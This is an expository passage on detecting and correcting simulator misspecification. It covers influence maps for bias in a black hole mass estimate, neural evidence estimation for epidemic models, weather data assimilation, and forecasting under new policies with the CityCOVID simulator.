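Refitting a slow simulator for each suspected component takes a lot of computing. *When precision exceeds fidelity* (Yantovski-Barth, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less computing to estimate how much a fault in one component biases a parameter elsewhere. The method calculates an influence map, which measures how the parameter's posterior mean responds to a small change in each observation.

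Let $\theta$ be the parameter of interest and $\mu$ its posterior mean. Let $\tilde{d}$ be the list of observations and $\tilde{m}$ the simulator's outputs, each divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The influence map is

$$a = \frac{\partial \mu}{\partial \tilde{d}} = \text{Cov}_{\text{post}}\big[\theta,\ \tilde{m}\big],$$

the covariance, over draws from the posterior, between the parameter and each output. If draws with a high $\theta$ also predict many deaths, then an increase in recorded deaths makes those draws fit better and raises the mean of $\theta$. The formula is exact for normally distributed noise of known size. A discrepancy $\tilde{\delta}$ in the data, measured in the same units, then shifts the estimate by approximately

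$$\Delta\mu = a^{\top}\tilde{\delta}.$$

In the earlier one-parameter example, the simulator predicts $\theta$ hospitalizations, 10 per cent of which end in death, and the error scales are 100 hospitalizations and 15 deaths. The posterior variance of $\theta$ is 6,923, so the influence map's entries are $6923/100 = 69$ for hospitalizations and $0.10 \times 6923/15 = 46$ for deaths. If the simulator omits 50 deaths, the discrepancy is $50/15 = 3.33$ error scales, and the map predicts that $\theta$ will be too high by $46 \times 3.33 = 154$, the same shift that refitting gave.

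In a real problem the modeller has to estimate $\tilde{\delta}$. Yantovski-Barth and colleagues hold the other parameters at their best-fitting values, replace the suspect component with a much more flexible one, and refit only that component. The resulting change in the simulator's output is their estimate of the discrepancy. The flexible component also fits some of the noise, so they repeat the procedure on 200 artificial datasets generated by the original model and subtract the average change from their estimate.

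### The mass of a black hole

They applied this to the black hole at the centre of the galaxy NGC 4697. Gas orbits the centre at a speed that depends on the combined mass of the black hole and the stars inside the orbit. The ALMA telescope had observed the gas twice, once with about eight times finer resolution. The team fitted five models with different distributions of stellar mass. They took the distribution from images of the galaxy in two models and estimated it from the motion of the gas in the other three, using the Sérsic, Nuker and Core-Sérsic formulas.

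The five models' results differed by far more than their error bars. Astronomers measure such differences in dex, or powers of ten, so 0.1 dex is a difference of about 26 per cent. Within each group of models, the spread was 0.08 to 0.10 dex, or 2 to 20 times the average statistical error.

All five models also made the simplifying assumption that the brightness of the gas falls exponentially with distance from the centre. The team replaced this with a free brightness value for each pixel and used the influence maps to calculate how much the assumption had biased each mass estimate. The table gives the bias in dex, with the standard deviation of the shifts in the artificial datasets.

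| Model of the stars | Lower resolution | Higher resolution |
|---|---|---|
| From images (two versions) | 0.001 or less | 0.001 or less, in either direction |
| Sérsic | 0.221 ± 0.047 | 0.009 ± 0.012 |
| Nuker | 0.094 ± 0.035 | 0.004 ± 0.018 |
| Core-Sérsic | 0.086 ± 0.035 | 0.013 ± 0.019 |

In the lower-resolution data, the three models without images overestimated the black hole's mass by 0.086 to 0.221 dex, or 22 to 66 per cent. At that resolution, the gas motions cannot be used to separate the black hole's mass from that of the stars closest to it. The fit compensated for the wrong gas brightness by changing the distribution of the stars, which changed the mass left for the black hole. Images of the stars or sharper observations of the gas prevented this.

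The correction brought the two observations into agreement. The average mass from the three models fell from 124 million to 91 million solar masses. The sharper observation, after its own small correction, gave 92 million. This is good evidence for the diagnosis, because the team did not use the sharper observation to correct the other one.

The Sérsic correction is less certain. For each model, Yantovski-Barth and colleagues used the influence map to estimate how much variance noise would cause in the estimate, then compared this with the posterior variance. The ratio should be near 1 when a linear approximation works well. It was between 0.93 and 1.44 for every fit except the Sérsic fit to the lower-resolution data, where it was 3.3. That fit also needed the largest correction. They recommend confirming large shifts with a full refit.

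The maps needed 512 simulator runs per model and dataset, compared with about a million for the original fit. For CityCOVID, the surrogate could supply the runs. The modeller could replace the constant death probability with one that varies weekly, and calculate how far the old assumption had shifted the transmission rate. The 2025 Stein fit would suit this method better than the MCMC fits because Robertson and colleagues fixed its noise sizes, which the formula requires. However, the method only tests components the modeller already suspects.

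### Errors that all models share

Why did the disagreement between the models not reveal the problem with the gas? If model $k$ has the influence map $a_k$ and the models' average map is $\bar{a}$, a shared discrepancy shifts that model's estimate by

$$a_k^{\top}\tilde{\delta} = \bar{a}^{\top}\tilde{\delta} + (a_k - \bar{a})^{\top}\tilde{\delta}.$$

The first term on the right is the same for every model, so it shifts all the estimates together, and only the second term affects their spread. In the lower-resolution data, the estimates from the three models without images were too high by an average of 0.13 dex, or 36 per cent, and comparing them with one another could not have revealed this error. Their spread increased only because the Sérsic model responded more strongly than the other two.

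The IMABC and MCMC forecasts of CityCOVID use the same fixed death probability, so comparing them with each other cannot show how much error comes from it.

### Comparing rival models by their evidence

Once the modeller has written several versions of the simulator, each with a different repair, the next task is to compare them. One measure is the evidence, which is the probability a model gave to the data before fitting:

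$$p(x) = \int p(x \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

The Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' evidence. Suppose 150 of 1,000 hospital patients died, with an error scale of 15 deaths. A model that fixes the death probability at 10 per cent predicts 100 deaths, so its evidence is about 0.0001. A flexible model that allows any probability from 5 to 25 per cent spreads its predictions evenly over 50 to 250 deaths, so its evidence is about $1/200 = 0.005$. The Bayes factor is 49 in favour of the flexible model. If only 110 patients had died, it would be 4 in favour of the fixed model, because the flexible model also gives probability to many outcomes that did not happen.

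Another model keeps the death probability at 10 per cent but adds between 0 and 200 deaths in nursing homes. Its evidence for 150 deaths is also about 0.005, so we can't choose between this repair and the free death probability from the total alone. We need data for which the two repairs predict different results, such as deaths by age or place.

Evidence is usually hard to calculate for a simulator. In *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*, Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026) train a neural network on simulated datasets to estimate the evidence. They also use the estimate to test a single model, rejecting it at the 5 per cent level if the evidence for the real data is lower than for 95 per cent of datasets simulated from the model.

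They tried this on 1,000 artificial epidemics from an SIR model with 100 people and ten time steps. The table shows how often the test rejected the true model and four alternatives, after a correction for multiple testing. It also gives the average squared error of each model's predictions after fitting.

| Model | Difference from the true model | Rejected | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIR | None | 4% | 0.163 |
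| Constant hazard | Risk does not depend on the number infected | 42% | 0.085 |
| SI | Nobody recovers | 42% | 0.128 |
| SIRS | Immunity can fade | 4% | 0.120 |
| SEIR | Infected people are not infectious at first | 35% | 0.912 |

The constant hazard model had the lowest prediction error even though it leaves out contagion. Choosing the model with the lowest error would have selected it in 90 per cent of the trials, the SI model in the rest, and the true model in none. A repair that improves CityCOVID's fit could therefore still be wrong. The evidence test made fewer mistakes of this kind, but it rejected each wrong model in only a minority of trials. It almost never rejected SIRS, probably because slow loss of immunity is nearly undetectable in a short epidemic.

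Chatha and colleagues then compared seven explanations for an influenza outbreak on the island of Tristan da Cunha in 1971. Of the 284 islanders, 273 became ill and 92 had two attacks. After correction for multiple testing, the test rejected none of the seven models at the 5 per cent level, even though in one of them nobody could catch the disease twice. The Bayes factors, however, gave strong evidence against that model and favoured two others, one in which people remain susceptible for a while after recovery and another in which the virus mutates. An earlier analysis had ranked the mutation model only in the middle. There is no direct evidence of a new strain on the island, and influenza usually takes months to evolve one, so the cause of the second wave remains uncertain.

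The method needed only 2,000 simulations per model, which is feasible for CityCOVID. It uses single runs, so it accounts for random variation between them. But the network works poorly on long data series, so Chatha and colleagues reduced 59 daily counts to 20 averages. Chicago's two 95-day series would need even more compression.

Evidence can also be misleading when every candidate is wrong. In the black hole study, the Nuker model had the highest evidence in the lower-resolution data and the lowest in the sharper data. For the two datasets combined, weighting by evidence would have given 99.6 per cent of the weight to the Core-Sérsic model and hidden most of the disagreement between models. Yantovski-Barth and colleagues therefore gave the models equal weights.

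### Corrections in weather forecasting

Weather centres can look for a fault before other parts of the model have had time to compensate for it. Several times a day, they correct a short forecast with new observations and start the next forecast from the result, a process called data assimilation. If the model were unbiased, the corrections would average about zero. If they lower the modelled temperature over a tropical ocean by an average of 0.3 °C every six hours, the model is probably warming that region 1.2 °C a day too much.

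Meteorologists can map the average corrections by place, height and time of day, and compare them with the heating that each part of the model produces. If excess heating appears at the height and time of simulated thunderstorms, for example, the rules for thunderstorms are the most likely source. The short interval between corrections matters because after ten days, an error in tropical heating may have changed the winds over Europe. But biased instruments can also cause a steady correction, because the model is repeatedly adjusted toward their wrong readings and then drifts away again.

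A related method, weak-constraint 4D-Var, estimates the model's error directly. As Smyl explains, it adds an error $\xi_k$ to each step of the model, so that

$$x_{k+1} = M(x_k) + \xi_k,$$

where $x_k$ is the state of the atmosphere and $M$ is the model. It then looks for the starting state and errors that best fit the observations, with a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \xi_k^{\top}Q^{-1}\xi_k$ for large errors. The result depends on $Q$, the assumed covariance of the errors. If $Q$ is too small, the method trusts the model too much, and if it is too large, the method attributes too much of the misfit to the model.

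The same idea could help with a hospital simulator. Each morning, the modeller sets the simulated ward to the real number of patients, and the next morning compares the day's simulated patient movements with the records. The table gives daily averages for two possible faults.

| | Simulator | Records if its death probability is too low | Records if it omits nursing home deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
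| Admissions | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Discharges | 54 | 51 | 54 |
| Deaths in hospital | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Deaths elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Both faults make the total number of deaths three too low, but only a wrong death probability also makes discharges three too high. The transmission rate cannot hide this difference because the modeller resets the ward every day.

### Correcting next week's forecast

A forecaster who needs an answer by tomorrow may not have time to find the fault. The quickest correction is to subtract the model's past bias from its output. The US National Weather Service has issued forecasts corrected in a similar way since 1968, using regression equations that relate a model's past output to what instruments later recorded. These equations need about two years of output from a nearly unchanged model, and upgrading the model usually makes them less accurate.

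Another remedy is to fit a discrepancy term, as Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed. In the version that Tuo and Wu analyse, the correction at a new point is a weighted sum of past errors, and the weights depend on how similar the old and new conditions are. If the simulator was 10 deaths too low last week and the assumed correlation with next week is 0.95, the method adds 9.5 deaths to next week's forecast. For a policy whose assumed correlation with last week is 0.1, it adds one death. Far from the data, the forecast therefore returns to the uncorrected simulator's, with wider uncertainty.

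Woody, Ghaffari and Hund (2019), in *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors*, conclude that a fitted discrepancy improves predictions only under conditions that the data cover. For other conditions, they leave it out and use

$$p_w(\theta \mid y) \propto e^{-w\,l(y,\theta)}\,\pi(\theta),$$

where $\pi$ is the prior, $l$ measures the misfit and $w$ controls how much the data count. If $l$ is the negative log-likelihood, $w = 1$ gives the ordinary posterior. A value of 1/7 would roughly undo the repeated counting of overlapping weekly averages in the CityCOVID fits. Woody and colleagues choose $w$ so that the intervals for the parameters have the right coverage under an assumed form of discrepancy. This makes the uncertainty more realistic but does not remove the bias.

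### Forecasting under a new policy

Suppose a simulator predicts that 200 people a week go to hospital and 10 per cent of them die, which gives 20 deaths. The records show 30. Either 15 per cent of patients really die, or the simulator omits 10 deaths a week in care homes. The simulator forecasts 220 admissions for next week. The city is also considering two policies. Restrictions would halve admissions from 200 to 100 without affecting care homes, while protective measures would cut care home deaths to two a week without affecting admissions. The table shows the forecast deaths with each correction, followed by the real number under each explanation.

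| | Next week | Restrictions | Care home protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected simulator | 22 | 10 | 20 |
| Add 10 deaths to the output | 32 | 20 | 30 |
| Raise the death probability to 15% | 33 | 15 | 30 |
| Add a rule for care home deaths | 32 | 20 | 22 |
| **Reality if 15% of patients die** | 33 | 15 | 30 |
| **Reality if care home deaths are missing** | 32 | 20 | 22 |

All three corrections predict next week's deaths to within one, whatever the fault, so an accurate forecast for that week does not show which correction is safe to use for the policies. Their forecasts differ once a policy changes the conditions. If 15 per cent of patients die, adding 10 deaths overpredicts deaths under the restrictions by a third. If care home deaths are missing, the same shift is right for the restrictions, but it hides the whole benefit of protecting care homes. Policymakers relying on that forecast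 would reject a policy that saves eight lives a week.

Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014), in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, propose putting the error term inside the model, in its least reliable part. Their approach suits models that combine well-established laws with rougher approximations. In a hospital model, the bookkeeping is reliable because every patient who enters must leave, die or still be there. The death probability is an approximation, so the modeller could write it as $0.10 + \epsilon$ and estimate the distribution of $\epsilon$ from the data. The uncertainty then carries through to every output that depends on deaths in hospital, including unrecorded quantities. A discrepancy term fitted to recorded deaths cannot do this, because it has no link to other outputs.

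Oliver and colleagues require that the approximation stay within the conditions in which the modeller has tested it, even if the model as a whole goes outside them. Forecasting the effect of an untried school closure is therefore acceptable if the wards stay about as full as they were in the data, but not if they overflow, because the death probability might then change. The error term also has to be in the right part of the model. If care home deaths are missing, putting the error term in the hospital death probability gives the wrong forecasts in the third row of the table. Epidemic models also have fewer reliable laws to build on than models in physics do. Chatha and colleagues describe models of living systems as much more abstract than those of cosmology or particle physics.

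Only repairing the mechanism can get all three columns right under either explanation, but it requires the most knowledge. A rule for care home deaths needs its own parameters, and fitting them to total deaths alone would let them compensate for other faults in the model. The modeller would need death counts by place of death, ideally from a period when care home outbreaks and hospital admissions did not rise and fall together.

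Chicago's officials could have corrected week-ahead forecasts of beds and deaths with a simple shift. But Argonne National Laboratory's *How the Model Works* also presents CityCOVID as a way to study interventions, such as limits on particular activities or different school schedules. An intervention that changes who becomes infected can also change the share of people who die outside hospital, so a shift based on the first wave could produce the wrong ranking of interventions.
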